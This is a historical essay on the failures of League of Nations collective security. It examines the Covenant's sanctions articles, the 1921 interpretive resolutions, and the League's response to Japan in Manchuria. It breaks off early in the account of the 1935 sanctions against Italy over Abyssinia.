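# Collective security failures from Manchuria and Abyssinia to the UN Security Council

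## What collective security asks of states, and what League members signed

Collective security is an arrangement in which all members of a group of states promise to act against any member that commits aggression, whoever the victim is. Governments first wrote such a promise into a general treaty in 1919, when the Paris Peace Conference adopted the Covenant of the League of Nations. The Covenant came into force on 10 January 1920, and the League lasted until April 1946. Two major tests of the promise were Japan's seizure of Manchuria from China, which began in September 1931, and Italy's invasion of Abyssinia (Ethiopia) in October 1935. League members imposed no sanctions on Japan. They imposed economic sanctions on Italy but left out oil, and Italy conquered Abyssinia anyway. The founders of the United Nations renewed the promise in another form in the UN Charter in 1945.

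Sanctions are penalties on a state that breaks a rule. In this history, the word means economic penalties, such as a ban on trade or loans, unless "military" comes before it.

### Alliances, concerts and neutrality

An alliance also binds states to help one another, but its members choose their partners, usually have a particular enemy in mind, and owe nothing to outsiders. A concert is looser because the great powers manage crises by consulting one another and do not promise any action in advance. The Concert of Europe worked this way after the Napoleonic Wars, and the powers revived it for the congresses of Paris in 1856 and Berlin in 1878.

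A state that wanted no part in a war usually chose neutrality. A neutral had rights against both belligerents and duties towards both, above all the duty to treat them alike. *International Conflict and Collective Security* (Hogan, 1955) describes nineteenth-century lawyers as regarding war as a fact outside the law and passing no judgement on who had started it. Neutrality helped to keep wars from spreading. But a state cannot be neutral and take part in collective security, which obliges it to penalise the attacker and help the victim.

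Under collective security, every member promises to act against any aggressor, whoever the victim is. A member must be ready to act against a friend or its best customer on behalf of a country with which it may have no dealings.

### What the promise needs in order to work

The members have to agree quickly on who the aggressor is. Each side in a war claims self-defence, the facts arrive late and mixed with propaganda, and other governments have their own reasons for believing one version or the other. But as Hogan points out, delay favours the state that has already taken what it wanted by surprise.

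Agreement is no use unless states have enough combined power to make the aggressor stop. In Paris in February 1919, the French delegates called for an international force, arguing that the League could impose peace only if the whole world knew it had the means to do so at once. The British and American delegates would not accept such a force.

An embargo costs the embargoing country sales and may provoke retaliation. A state that is itself under threat will readily accept such losses, but under collective security, states must accept them even when their own interests are not at stake. This encourages free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit of enforcement while leaving the burden to others. If sanctions stop an aggressor, every country is safer, including those that kept trading with it. A government may therefore want the aggressor stopped but prefer that other countries give up their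 trade. When enough governments reason this way, enforcement fails even though they all wanted it to succeed.

### The Covenant, article by article

Every member sat in the League's Assembly. On the smaller Council, the great powers that belonged to the League held permanent seats, and the Assembly elected the other members, four at first and nine by 1926. Under Article 5, a decision in either body needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, except on procedure or where the Covenant expressly provided otherwise. A state outside the Council also took a seat there while the Council discussed a matter that specially affected it. Both parties to a dispute could therefore expect a seat and a vote.

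In Article 10, the members agreed to respect one another's territory and political independence and to preserve them against external aggression. If aggression occurred or was threatened, the Council had to "advise upon the means" of fulfilling this duty. Its advice was not binding and required unanimity, including the votes of any parties to the dispute. The drafters did not define aggression. According to *Question of defining aggression* (1952), a historical study by the UN Secretary-General, so many states opposed Article 10 or had serious reservations about it that the League could not base its policy on it.

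Governments made more use of Article 11, which required less of them. It made any war or threat of war a concern of the whole League, whether or not it directly affected a member, and any member could have the Secretary-General summon the Council immediately. The Council could take whatever action it thought wise without first finding anyone guilty. In practice, this meant negotiation and moral pressure. Decisions again had to be unanimous, with the disputants' votes included. By the end of 1939 the League had dealt with 66 political disputes, and governments had invoked Article 11, alone or with other articles, in 30 of them.

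Sanctions depended on promises about procedure, not on either of these articles. Article 12 required members with a serious dispute to submit it to arbitration, a court or the Council, and barred them from going to war until three months after the award, judgement or report. The Council had six months to report. Under Article 13, members agreed not to attack a member that complied with an award or judgement.

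Article 15 governed disputes that came to the Council. The Council tried to settle the dispute and, if it failed, published a report with recommendations, which a majority could adopt. The report had legal force only if every Council member other than the parties agreed to it. In that case, no League member could go to war with a party that accepted the recommendations. Otherwise, members were free to take whatever action they thought necessary "for the maintenance of right and justice". Either party could have the dispute moved to the Assembly by asking within fourteen days. An Assembly report had the same force as a unanimous Council report if all the Council members and a majority of the other League members voted for it, again excluding the parties.

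The Covenant did not forbid war altogether. A state could fight lawfully if it went through the procedure, waited the required three months and faced a divided Council. The French delegate at Paris recognised this in April 1919. He said that under the clause on divided reports the whole idea of obligation disappeared, and that France would have to go on making separate alliances.

Article 16 was the sanctions clause. A member that went to war in disregard of Articles 12, 13 or 15 was "ipso facto" (by that very fact) deemed to have committed an act of war against all the others. The list did not include Article 10, so aggression as such did not set off sanctions; a war begun in breach of the procedure did. The other members then undertook several things:

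- to cut off all trade and financial relations with the offender immediately;
- to prohibit all dealings between their own nationals and its nationals;
- to prevent all dealings between its nationals and those of any other state, whether or not that state belonged to the League;
- to support one another so as to keep down the losses from these measures, and to let the forces of co-operating members cross their territory.

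Each member had a separate duty to impose the embargo once a breach occurred. As the United Nations study notes, this duty did not in principle depend on any decision by the Council. For military measures, the Council's duty was only to recommend what forces each government should contribute, and a government could decline. The Council could also vote to expel an offender if all its other members agreed.

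An early British draft went further and would have put the offender automatically at war with all the other members. The drafters dropped this wording because the United States Constitution leaves declarations of war to Congress.

Article 17 extended the scheme to non-members. When a member had a dispute with a non-member, the League had to invite the non-member to accept the obligations of membership for that dispute, on conditions set by the Council. If the non-member refused and went to war against a member, Article 16 applied to it as well.

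### The resolutions of October 1921

The negotiators in Paris left open who would decide whether a breach had occurred, and Article 16 did not specify anyone. In December 1920 the Assembly asked the Council to appoint an International Blockade Committee to study the matter, and the committee collected what governments had learned from blockading Germany during the war. On 4 October 1921 the Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions on the use of Article 16, based on the committee's report. Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions*, a New Zealand newspaper page from December 1935, reproduces them in full.

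The fourth resolution gave each member the duty "to decide for itself" whether a breach of the Covenant had taken place. A member that found a breach could not then neglect its duties without breaking the treaty. The Council could send out its own opinion with an invitation to act, and it would recommend a starting date and a plan for joint action. The ninth resolution allowed some states to postpone their measures if that helped the common plan or reduced their losses. Members could begin by withdrawing only the heads of their diplomatic missions, then increase the pressure in stages if it had to go on for long. They were to cut off food for civilians only if all other measures were clearly inadequate. Under the third resolution, the offender's "act of war" entitled the other members to declare war but did not by itself create a state of war.

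The delegates had disagreed over who should judge whether a breach had occurred. Taylor (1925), in *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, reports that Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia wanted the Council alone to determine the breach and order the penalties, and that Carlo Schanzer of Italy also thought it dangerous to let each state decide for itself. The Dutch delegate insisted that states remain free to judge for themselves. Britain supported him, as did Lord Robert Cecil, who sat for South Africa but thought members would be morally bound to act together once the Council had given its judgement. The Japanese delegate wanted each state to keep its right to decide, but wanted the execution centralised in the Council.

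The Assembly meant these rules to guide members only until amendments to Article 16, proposed at the same session, came into force. *Proposed Amendments to the Covenant of the League of Nations* (Finch, 1922) sets the new text beside the old. Under the new text, the Council would have given an opinion on whether a breach had taken place, without counting the votes of the attacker or the attacked. Too few members ratified it, so the old Article 16 remained in the treaty, with the provisional rules still in use.

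To see the difference, suppose that two members, Ardia and Belmar, both claim a port. Ardia refuses arbitration, ignores the Council and sends in its army, plainly breaching Article 12. Under Article 16 as members signed it, every other member must immediately stop trading with Ardia and lending to it. Corland, a neighbour that sends Ardia a third of its coal exports, loses a good market. But the other members also lose their trade with Ardia, and they have promised to help Corland bear its loss.

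Suppose the same invasion happens under the resolutions of 1921, and Ardia's own vote does not prevent the Council from finding against it. The Council sends its reasons to all members and invites them to act from the first of the month. Dorvia, which is far away and on good terms with Ardia, reads the papers and concludes that Belmar fired first. In its judgement there has been no breach, so it has no obligation to act. Corland accepts that Ardia broke the Covenant, but asks to postpone its coal embargo because its miners would lose their work. A naval power also accepts the finding. It recalls its ambassador, stops selling arms, and indicates that it may do more if the war drags on. Each of the three can cite a resolution that covers its conduct, while Ardia still has its coal and holds the port.

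The resolutions had perhaps not changed much about who decides. A Belgian delegate, de Brouckère, reviewed the question for the Council in 1926 and concluded that the Covenant had always left each member to decide for itself. He added that a member which refused to act in an obvious case would be violating the treaty and might be expelled. But he thought gradual and partial sanctions were incompatible with the text, and he called it almost ridiculous to recall a few ambassadors under an article that required a complete break. The Blockade Committee had got round the word "immediately" by taking it to mean the earliest moment at which the members could act unanimously.

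A Dutch colleague, Rutgers, doubted in 1928 that the wording mattered much. He wrote that when the time came to act, governments would not be guided by interpretations or lawyers' deductions, and everything would depend on whether the principle of Article 16 was "a living reality". He had a point, but a government that wants to stay out needs a reason it can give in public, and the 1921 interpretations provided one. Hogan similarly says that they were later used to justify slow and ineffective action.

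### Why members wanted discretion

The United States had been the League's chief sponsor but never joined it. The Senate's decisive vote came on 19 March 1920, ten weeks after the Covenant took effect. In August 1921 the United States signed a separate peace treaty with Germany. The notes in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations* quote the treaty's provision that no League action would bind the United States without its express consent.

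For Britain this was a practical difficulty. Members had undertaken to stop an offender's trade with all countries, including non-members, and if that required a blockade, the Royal Navy would have to do most of the enforcing. British warships would then be turning back merchant ships from the United States, the world's largest neutral. The two countries had quarrelled over this between 1914 and 1917, and when they settled the dispute in 1927, each reserved its legal position for any future war. Stanley Baldwin said in 1934 that he would not let the navy blockade any country until he knew where the American government stood.

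American membership might not have removed the difficulty. One of the reservations put before the Senate in November 1919 would have preserved the United States' right to let nationals of an offending country keep trading with Americans if they lived outside that country.

Smaller states also feared what sanctions might do to them. Denmark, Norway and Sweden asked that the Council be able to excuse a member for which sanctions "might entail serious danger". The Swedish government worried that a great power deprived of vital supplies by a blockade might occupy a small neighbour to get them back. Switzerland, where 15 percent of residents were foreigners, objected that a ban on dealings with an offender's nationals would mean economic war inside its borders.

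Canada worried that competitors not bound by Article 16 would free-ride on an embargo by taking its export customers. Canada also tried to have Article 10 removed, then settled for a resolution that would let each country's own authorities decide how far to use its forces. In 1923 twenty-nine members voted for the resolution, including every great power then in the League, and twenty-two abstained or were absent. Persia cast the only vote against. Its delegate explained that it was a small country surrounded by non-members and needed the full guarantee. Under the unanimity rule that vote defeated the resolution, but it did not change how the other governments saw their obligations.

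The American absence explains only part of this. The Scandinavian and Swiss objections came from geography and would have remained even if the United States had joined. Hogan judges the American refusal a serious blow but not a fatal one, and points out that the League settled a number of disputes in the 1920s without American help. Most of those disputes did not require a blockade, however, and when one was considered, a British cabinet had to think first about American trade.

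### The attempt to tighten the duty

The Assembly tried twice to restore what the resolutions had removed. The 1923 draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance would have required the Council to name the victim of aggression within four days of the League's Secretary-General being notified of the fighting, and then to decide which sanctions to apply. Twenty-nine governments commented, and at least twelve doubted that anyone could reliably identify an aggressor, especially in so short a time.

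The Geneva Protocol of 2 October 1924 met this objection by making peaceful settlement compulsory. Every dispute would go to a court, to arbitrators or to the League, and a state that defied the procedure and went to war would mark itself as the aggressor. The Council would then call on the signatories to apply sanctions, and its call would oblige them to do so. Beneš, who presented the text to the Assembly, said that it closed two loopholes in the Covenant, which let members disregard the Council's recommendations and left everybody free to act if the Council was not unanimous. The duty now included military sanctions, but each state had to co-operate only as far as its geographical situation and armaments allowed.

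All 48 members voting in the Assembly recommended the Protocol. According to Miller (1925), in *The Geneva Protocol*, thirteen members had to ratify it, including three of the four great powers in the League, and even then it would bind no one until a disarmament conference had adopted a plan. When Miller wrote, sixteen states had signed and only Czechoslovakia had ratified.

On 12 March 1925 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Council that Britain would not ratify the Protocol. He thought it "most unwise" to add to existing liabilities when the absence of certain great states had already weakened the machinery for meeting them. The Protocol could formally have taken effect without one great power, but a blockade without the Royal Navy would have had little effect, and the Protocol never came into force. Its least demanding clause survived in December 1925, when the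 powers that had just signed the Locarno security treaties assured Germany, which was about to join the League, that a member need resist aggression only as far as its military situation and geographical position allowed. When Japanese troops moved in Manchuria in September 1931, the League's rules for sanctions were still the provisional resolutions of 1921.

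## Manchuria, 1931–1933: why the League never voted sanctions on Japan

Manchuria was the north-eastern part of China. Japan owned its main railway, the South Manchuria line, and kept a garrison called the Kwantung Army in a strip of land along the track. On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of that army set off a small explosion on the line near Mukden (now Shenyang). They blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked, and within a day Japanese troops held Mukden, Changchun and several other towns.

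According to the telegram summaries in the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* for 1931, the American vice-consul in Mukden reported on 20 September that the explosion was not the real cause of the occupation, and doubted that even Japan's own consular officials thought it was. On 22 September Washington told the League's Secretary-General, Sir Eric Drummond, that it did not have enough facts, but that the operation looked aggressive and carefully prepared. Within four days of the explosion, therefore, at least one great power had a fair idea of what had happened.

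### Seventeen months at Geneva

China appealed to the Council on 21 September under Article 11. The day before, the Chinese delegate had told the American consul in Geneva that he would have preferred to use other treaties, because Japan had a permanent seat on the Council and therefore a stronger position in the League.

On 22 September the Chinese delegate, Alfred Sze, asked the Council to send a commission of inquiry. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, disliked the idea because he thought Japan would never accept a commission and feared that outsiders would rally Japanese nationalists behind the army. The Council set the proposal aside for two months. On 30 September it unanimously adopted a resolution under which Japan would withdraw its troops into the railway zone as soon as possible, without a deadline. Japanese aircraft bombed the city of Chinchow eight days later.

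The Council tried again on 24 October, with a deadline of 16 November. The League of Nations (1931) resolution also suggested a permanent conciliation committee to deal with the railway quarrels once the troops had left. Thirteen members voted for it, but Article 11 required unanimity, so Japan's lone vote against it deprived it of legal force.

When the Council met again in Paris on 16 November, Japanese troops were advancing on Tsitsihar in the far north. That week Japan itself proposed a commission, as Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, reported in *The Chargé in France (Shaw) to the Secretary of State*. Stimson had sent Dawes to Paris to follow the session. On 10 December the Council unanimously set up a five-member commission under a British peer, Lord Lytton. The Japanese delegate, Kenkichi Yoshizawa, stated for the record that Japanese forces might still have to act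 against "bandits and lawless elements" in Manchuria. Chinese officials had already warned that the Japanese would be firmly entrenched by the time any commission arrived.

Japanese troops entered Chinchow in the first days of January 1932. On 28 January fighting spread to Shanghai, where the British, French and Americans had large interests, and the next day China invoked Articles 10 and 15 of the Covenant. On 12 February, the last day the Covenant allowed, China asked for the dispute to be referred to the Assembly, where the small states had a majority. Many of them had regarded Manchuria since September 1931 as a test of whether the League could protect them. On 11 March the Assembly declared that members should not recognise any situation brought about by means contrary to the Covenant, and appointed a Committee of Nineteen to follow the dispute.

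Japan withdrew from Shanghai after an agreement of 5 May 1932 but stayed in Manchuria, where its army had sponsored a new state called Manchukuo. The Lytton Commission signed its report on 4 September. Japan formally recognised Manchukuo on 15 September, and the League published the report on 2 October.

The commissioners rejected Japan's claim that its operations of 18 September were legitimate self-defence and found that Manchukuo had not come from a genuine independence movement. They also criticised China's disorder and its boycott of Japanese goods, and proposed a self-governing Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty. *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine*, a later U.S. State Department history, describes the report as dividing the blame equally. That description fits the report's account of the background to the dispute, but its two main findings both went against Japan.

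On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted its own report, based largely on Lytton's, by 42 votes to 1, with Siam abstaining. Yosuke Matsuoka led the Japanese delegation out of the hall, and on 27 March Japan gave the two years' notice that the Covenant required for withdrawal.

### How the legal path avoided Article 16

On 10 February 1932, the Labour MP Morgan Jones asked in the House of Commons whether the League Council had considered the economic and financial sanctions in Article 16. Anthony Eden, then a junior minister at the Foreign Office, replied, "No, Sir. This question has not arisen" (Hansard, 1932).

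This was accurate as a statement about the Council's agenda, since no member had formally invoked Article 16. Several features of the case had made the article easy to avoid.

The first reason the League never voted sanctions was that China brought the dispute under Article 11. This was sensible in September 1931, because the League had used the same article in 1925 to stop a Greek incursion into Bulgaria within days. Britain's delegate, Viscount Cecil (the Lord Robert Cecil of the 1921 debates), cited that case to the Council on 22 September. But Greece was a small country and gave way when the great powers told it to. Japan refused, and the Council could not outvote it under Article 11. While the dispute remained under that article, the Council could not issue a report that would put Japan in breach of the Covenant.

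The Covenant also did not forbid every use of force short of war. Thorne (1971), in *Viscount Cecil, the Government and the Far Eastern Crisis of 1931*, points out that China and Japan neither declared war nor broke off diplomatic relations between 1931 and 1933. Japan had an obvious reason to avoid calling the conflict a war, and the American consul in Geneva noted on 23 September that the Chinese were also reluctant to admit a state of war. The Chinese government faced a rival administration in Canton and a communist insurgency, and General Chiang Kai-shek opposed steps that might lead to open war with Japan.

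Japan pleaded self-defence throughout. In September 1931 it told the Council that its troops were protecting Japanese lives and the railway, and that most of them had already returned to the railway zone. The plea was stronger than it would have been for an army that had crossed a frontier, because Japan already had soldiers in Manchuria under treaties that China disputed. The Lytton Commission rejected the plea but accepted that the officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves. It also said that this was not a simple case of one country invading its neighbour.

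The Lytton Commission's inquiry also took most of 1932, and governments could hardly condemn Japan while the commission was still finding out what had happened. On 1 July the Assembly extended the six-month limit for its own report because the commission had not finished.

None of this made sanctions legally impossible. Under the 1921 resolutions, any member could have decided for itself that an undeclared war was still a war. The obstacles had also weakened by February 1933. The Assembly's report that month had the same force as a unanimous Council report, and China accepted it. Japan was then sending an army into the neighbouring province of Jehol, without waiting the three months that Article 12 required. Any government could have made a good case for invoking Article 16 that week, but none tried.

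China came closest to doing so a year earlier. On 8 January 1932 the American consul general in Nanking reported that the Chinese government intended to break off relations with Japan and appeal for economic sanctions under Article 16. A second telegram that day reported that the government had suspended these plans after studying a new American note. The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* for January 1932 includes both telegrams. The foreign minister, Eugene Chen, kept pressing for a more active policy and resigned on 25 January when Chiang prevailed. Four days later, with Shanghai under attack, China's formal request to the League cited Articles 10 and 15 but not Article 16.

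### What held Britain back

Some people in London were thinking about sanctions despite Eden's answer. Thorne, citing Cabinet minutes from the same day, 10 February, describes how J. H. Thomas, the minister for the Dominions, argued for abolishing Article 16. On 2 March a sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned Britain's defence, reported on economic sanctions against Japan. Thorne lists this report among the papers recording that the government was determined not to fight over Shanghai and was unable to do so anyway.

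A central British concern was that Japan might respond to an embargo by attacking the countries that imposed it. Britain had the most to lose within Japan's reach. The Chiefs of Staff wrote in their review for 1932 that the position was "about as bad as it could be", with all British territory in the Far East, the coast of India and Britain's shipping open to attack. The naval base at Singapore was unfinished, and the main fleet was weeks away in European waters. Britain could not defend Hong Kong, so it had reason to fear being the most prominent member of an embargo.

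This evidence needs care, because service chiefs have an interest in describing their position as desperate, and the review was also an argument for more money. Yet even Cecil, the League's best-known British champion, accepted much of the reasoning. In a memorandum to the Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, on 16 November 1931, he wrote that he gathered coercion was ruled out. Two months later he told Austen Chamberlain that he had long thought an economic blockade impracticable "except as a part of belligerent action". His memoirs, published in 1941, criticise Simon much more harshly than his letters of the time seem to justify.

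British interests were not all opposed to Japan's, either. On 17 February 1932 Simon told the Cabinet that British observers in Shanghai thought Japan was at fault but believed that, now the fighting had started, the foreign-run International Settlement would be safer if the Japanese won. Sir Robert Vansittart, the Foreign Office's senior official, thought a long departmental memorandum that month was to a large extent a reasoned case for Japan. Unlike Dorvia, the distant and friendly state in the earlier example, which misread the evidence, British ministers had few doubts about who had attacked whom, but they still had reasons to want the conflict over quickly, even if the outcome was unjust.

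The Depression made every economic measure harder to propose. Britain left the gold standard on 21 September 1931, the day China appealed to the League, and that autumn Herbert Hoover's administration was struggling with a banking crisis. The State Department's history says there was little support for sanctions in those conditions. It is harder to show that fear of losing the Japanese market decided British policy. Japan bought only a small share of British exports, and Lancashire's cotton mills, which were losing customers to Japanese competitors, might have welcomed a ban on Japanese cloth. The papers Thorne cites discuss ships and colonies much more than trade.

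Diplomats also argued for patience because Japan's civilian government had not ordered the attack and seemed unable to stop its army. Tsuneo Matsudaira, the Japanese ambassador in London, told Dawes in November that the situation at home was beyond the government's control, and Simon had separately heard that there might be a coup. Foreign diplomats in Tokyo advised against more pressure from Geneva because it might bring down the moderates. The cabinet fell in December 1931 even though no sanctions had been imposed.

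### Who was waiting for whom

The United States was outside the League, but it was Japan's largest trading partner and the strongest naval power in the Pacific after Japan. Stimson at first encouraged the League to act. According to a State Department narrative on ibiblio, he urged it on 5 October to use all its "pressure and authority" on both parties, while the American government acted independently. A few days later he let an American consul, Prentiss Gilbert, join the Council table. Gilbert could take part only in discussions of the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty in which most states had renounced war, and was otherwise to sit as an observer.

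Stimson was more explicit when he briefed Dawes for the November session. He did not want the United States "to push or lead", or to instigate League action. *How the United States “Led the League” in 1931* (1945) quotes these instructions to support its argument that Washington chose to follow.

Simon was prepared to follow Washington. In a late-night conversation on 18 November, he told Dawes that if China invoked more of the Covenant, the League should appoint a commission under Article 15 and, if that achieved nothing, proceed to Article 16. Dawes reported in *The Chargé in France (Shaw) to the Secretary of State* that Simon was inclined to go to the limit of the League's powers, whether or not success was likely, provided the United States independently took the same attitude.

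That was a large condition, and it is hard to know how seriously Simon meant the rest, because if he expected the condition not to be met, he could talk boldly about Article 16 without risk. Cecil, who was also in Paris, later wrote that Simon would not even propose withdrawing ambassadors from Tokyo.

Stimson gave part of an answer by telephone. On 19 November he told Dawes to stay away from any discussion of sanctions. He said the United States would probably not interfere with an embargo, but could itself do no more than denounce Japan's conduct and refuse to recognise treaties made under military pressure. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation* records him saying on 20 November that if the League went on to sanctions, "We will offer absolutely no obstacles to that at all." Dawes said that Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister and President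 of the Council, was entirely satisfied with the American position.

But Briand did not want to go ahead. In the same call Dawes said that he was very anxious for China not to invoke Article 15 yet. Stimson replied that Dawes must certainly not discourage Sze from doing so. He then told Dawes in confidence that if the League reached a deadlock over Article 16, he would seriously consider calling a conference in Washington under the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, in which the powers had promised to respect China's territory. He would not invoke that treaty while the League was dealing with the matter.

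Simon made British support depend on American policy, Stimson promised only to stand aside, and each had a further step in mind once the other had acted. Nobody refused outright to act. This was a variant of the free-riding problem, in which each government wanted to avoid being the one Japan blamed as well as the expense.

President Hoover had already ruled out sanctions in a memorandum to his Cabinet, probably written around 10 October 1931. He approved co-operation with the League in negotiation and conciliation, but considered sanctions a road to war. The 1945 article accepts reports that Stimson and some of his officials would have supported sanctions if all else failed, and that Hoover overruled them. Stimson's own record is less consistent. Shackford (1946), in *Stimson in 1931 opposed war with Japanese*, a United Press report on newly opened State Department files, reports that he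 called economic sanctions a "step to war" and told Dawes to keep a hand on Briand's "coat collar" so that the League did not move too rapidly. Stimson may have wanted the League to be free to act, but not in a way that drew in the United States.

In early 1932 the American and British governments reversed positions. Stimson now wanted a joint declaration under the Nine-Power Treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation* (1932) records that on 18 February he told the American chargé in London that any such action should come from at least the United States and Great Britain. London preferred to keep in line with the League, and Stimson eventually published his views alone, in a letter to Senator William Borah. On 10 March a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would join the United States in an embargo on loans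 to Japan. Hansard (1932) records that Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied that he knew of no American action and that the question of a British embargo "does not therefore arise".

### Did Washington hold the League back?

Historians and participants have argued since the 1930s about why the League never voted sanctions on Japan. The 1945 article blames Washington for withholding support. It argues that League members knew they could achieve nothing in the Far East without American support, and that they sought it at each critical point and failed to get it. Washington refused to help with the commission of inquiry proposed in September, when it might have mattered, but supported the one in December, which served mainly to postpone a decision. The article also suggests that, despite Hoover's position, Congress might have acted under public pressure once the League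 had imposed sanctions.

In his memoirs, Hoover relied on Cecil's book to argue that the European powers had made sanctions impossible. Thorne gives this argument little credit, because Hoover himself had ruled out American participation. He is equally doubtful of the British campaigners who later claimed that a firmer Foreign Secretary, with Stimson's help, could have forced the Japanese out. He thinks they avoided the hard questions, above all who would have fought if Japan had fought back.

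The evidence from November 1931 partly supports both accounts. American reluctance was a real difficulty for the League, which also made it a good excuse. Washington discouraged the League in September, and Dawes's instructions in November gave it little encouragement. Yet on 20 November the League had Stimson's assurance that the United States would not obstruct sanctions, and it still did not impose them. Briand still wanted to avoid Article 15, and the British had reasons for caution that American neutrality could not remove.

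The journalist Walter Lippmann offered a third explanation in 1944. He thought nobody stopped Japan mainly because China had not fought. This is harsh on a government that was already fighting several wars, and it leaves out the Chinese troops who fought stubbornly at Shanghai. Still, the League's members could hardly ignore that they would have been risking war with Japan on behalf of a state that was trying to avoid one.

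### How far an embargo could have hurt Japan

Japan depended heavily on foreign trade. In 1929, before the Depression cut Japan's sales, the United States bought a little over two-fifths of its exports, mostly raw silk. China took about a sixth and British India a little under a tenth. The United States also supplied nearly 30 percent of Japan's imports, and the British Empire about as much. Japanese mills bought most of their raw cotton from India and the United States. Sir Arthur Salter, a former head of the League's economic section, wrote to Simon in February 1932 that Japan was more susceptible than almost any other country to the threat of economic isolation.

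If every League member had stopped buying Japanese goods and the United States had not, Japan would have kept at least 42 percent of its export earnings, based on 1929 figures. Chinese merchants were already boycotting Japanese goods, so part of the loss from an embargo had happened before any government acted. Japan could have spent its silk earnings on American cotton, oil and machinery. The United States would have been an outside supplier, a state not bound by an embargo that can sell the target what others withhold. It would also have been an outside customer, which mattered at least as much here.

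If the United States had joined an embargo, Japan would have lost more than four-fifths of its export income and had few large markets left. American participation would therefore have decided whether the embargo worked. The British Empire was the next most important participant, because without it Japan could still have bought Indian cotton, Australian wool and Malayan rubber. France mattered less for its trade than because its absence would have given others a reason to stay out.

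The American share also explains why Stimson's promise of "no obstacles" was worth less than it sounded. He promised not to defend American merchants' right to trade with Japan, but he did not promise to stop them, which would have required Congress. His promise would have eased the old British worry about a blockade, but American ships would have kept sailing to Japan unless someone stopped them.

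A complete embargo would probably have done Japan severe damage within a year, but it is much less certain that it would have made Japan leave Manchuria. The Kwantung Army had shown little interest in what the League or its own government thought, and it might have looked for the embargoed supplies further south, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. Salter had changed his mind by 1936, when he said that sanctions were useless unless the countries imposing them were ready to back them with armed force.

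### What non-recognition achieved

The measure the powers did adopt, non-recognition, came from the United States. On 7 January 1932, after the fall of Chinchow, Stimson sent China and Japan identical notes. According to the text on ibiblio, the United States would not recognise any agreement between them that impaired American treaty rights in China, or any "situation, treaty or agreement" brought about by means contrary to the Pact of Paris. Hoover liked this policy, which became known as the Stimson doctrine, because it committed the country to nothing further.

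Britain announced on 9 January that it would send no such note and instead asked Tokyo to confirm that foreigners could still trade freely in Manchuria. France and the Netherlands also declined to send one. The fighting in Shanghai made the idea more attractive. Another U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation* shows that Stimson telephoned Geneva in March to find out whether the Assembly would adopt it. The resolution of 11 March turned an American statement of policy into a position that League members shared.

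Diplomatic non-recognition of Manchukuo held fairly well. Apart from Japan, only El Salvador had recognised Manchukuo by the end of 1934. Italy and Germany did so later in the decade, as they moved towards alliance with Japan. The Soviet Union sold Manchukuo its share of a Manchurian railway in 1935 and dealt with its officials without formally recognising it. When Japan surrendered in 1945, China did not have to undo a generally accepted transfer of title.

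None of this affected who controlled the territory in the meantime. Japan occupied Jehol early in 1933, and the truce of 31 May left it in possession of everything it had taken. Non-recognition involved no enforcement and almost no expense for the states that practised it, which helps to explain why so many agreed to it. The 1945 article calls it the "final substantive surrender". That seems too strong if it means governments gave up a plan to enforce the Covenant, since they never had one. But the note of 7 January did lead China to put off its request for Article 16 sanctions, and it gave governments an alternative they could all adopt.

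The only material measure taken after the Assembly's verdict applied equally to China and Japan. On 27 February 1933 Simon announced that Britain would stop licensing arms exports to either country. China needed imported weapons far more than Japan, which made most of its own. No other major supplier joined, and Britain lifted the ban on 13 March. The League set up a sub-committee to study arms exports. In June a member of Parliament asked whether governments had considered a general ban on imports from Japan, and Eden answered that they had not (Hansard, 1933).

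## Abyssinia, 1935–1936: the sanctions the League did impose on Italy

Italy, like Japan, was a great power with a permanent seat on the League Council. On 3 October 1935 its army invaded Abyssinia, another League member, from the Italian colony of Eritrea. The League had taken seventeen months to reach a verdict on Manchuria, and its members had then done nothing to enforce it. This time the Council reached a verdict in four days, and by the end of January 1936 about fifty governments were applying sanctions.

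### Why members acted this time

The League had little to investigate. The quarrel had started in December 1934 with a clash at Walwal, a group of wells that both Italy and Abyssinia claimed. Abyssinia asked for arbitration. Italy demanded an apology, compensation and a salute to its flag, and spent most of 1935 openly shipping soldiers and equipment to East Africa. *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936) reprints the League's minutes and reports. On 4 September, Italy's delegate, Baron Pompeo Aloisi, told the Council that his country reserved "full liberty" to protect its colonies and interests. On 22 September, he said the means in the Covenant could not settle a case like Abyssinia's.

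Emperor Haile Selassie had pulled his troops back from the frontier so that nobody could call Abyssinia the aggressor, according to *League of Nations Sanctions*, a short history of the episode. A committee of six Council members could rely on Italy's own announcements for the remaining evidence. The Italian high commissioner in Eritrea had proclaimed that he had ordered his troops across the Mareb, the border river, and Italian telegrams described the bombing of Adowa the same morning.

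The law was also simpler than in 1931. Abyssinia had appealed under Article 15 in March, so the waiting period in Article 12 plainly bound Italy. On 5 October Abyssinia invoked Article 16 by name, which China had never done. The committee stated that Article 16 could apply without a formal declaration of war, which members had left unsettled over Manchuria.

Sanctions still depended on the larger powers' willingness to act. Smith (1977), drawing on Cabinet papers in *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, thinks the League would probably not have acted without a British lead. He lists public opinion among the pressures that pushed a reluctant Cabinet into giving one.

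The best-known evidence of that opinion is the Peace Ballot, for which volunteers took a questionnaire on the League and disarmament to households across Britain between November 1934 and June 1935. The League of Nations Union, a large British pressure group, organised the campaign, and Lord Cecil chaired it. According to The National Archives' *Votes for Peace*, Cecil told ministers on 23 July that half a million people had helped and that eleven and a half million of a possible thirty million had voted.

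The fifth question asked whether, if a nation insisted on attacking another, other nations should combine to stop it by economic and other non-military measures and, "if necessary", by military ones. Ashley's *The Peace Ballot*, the campaign's official history, gives nearly final totals from 11,087,660 forms. On economic measures, 9,627,606 people answered yes and 607,165 no. On military measures, 6,506,777 answered yes, 2,262,261 answered no, and 2,263,194 left the question blank.

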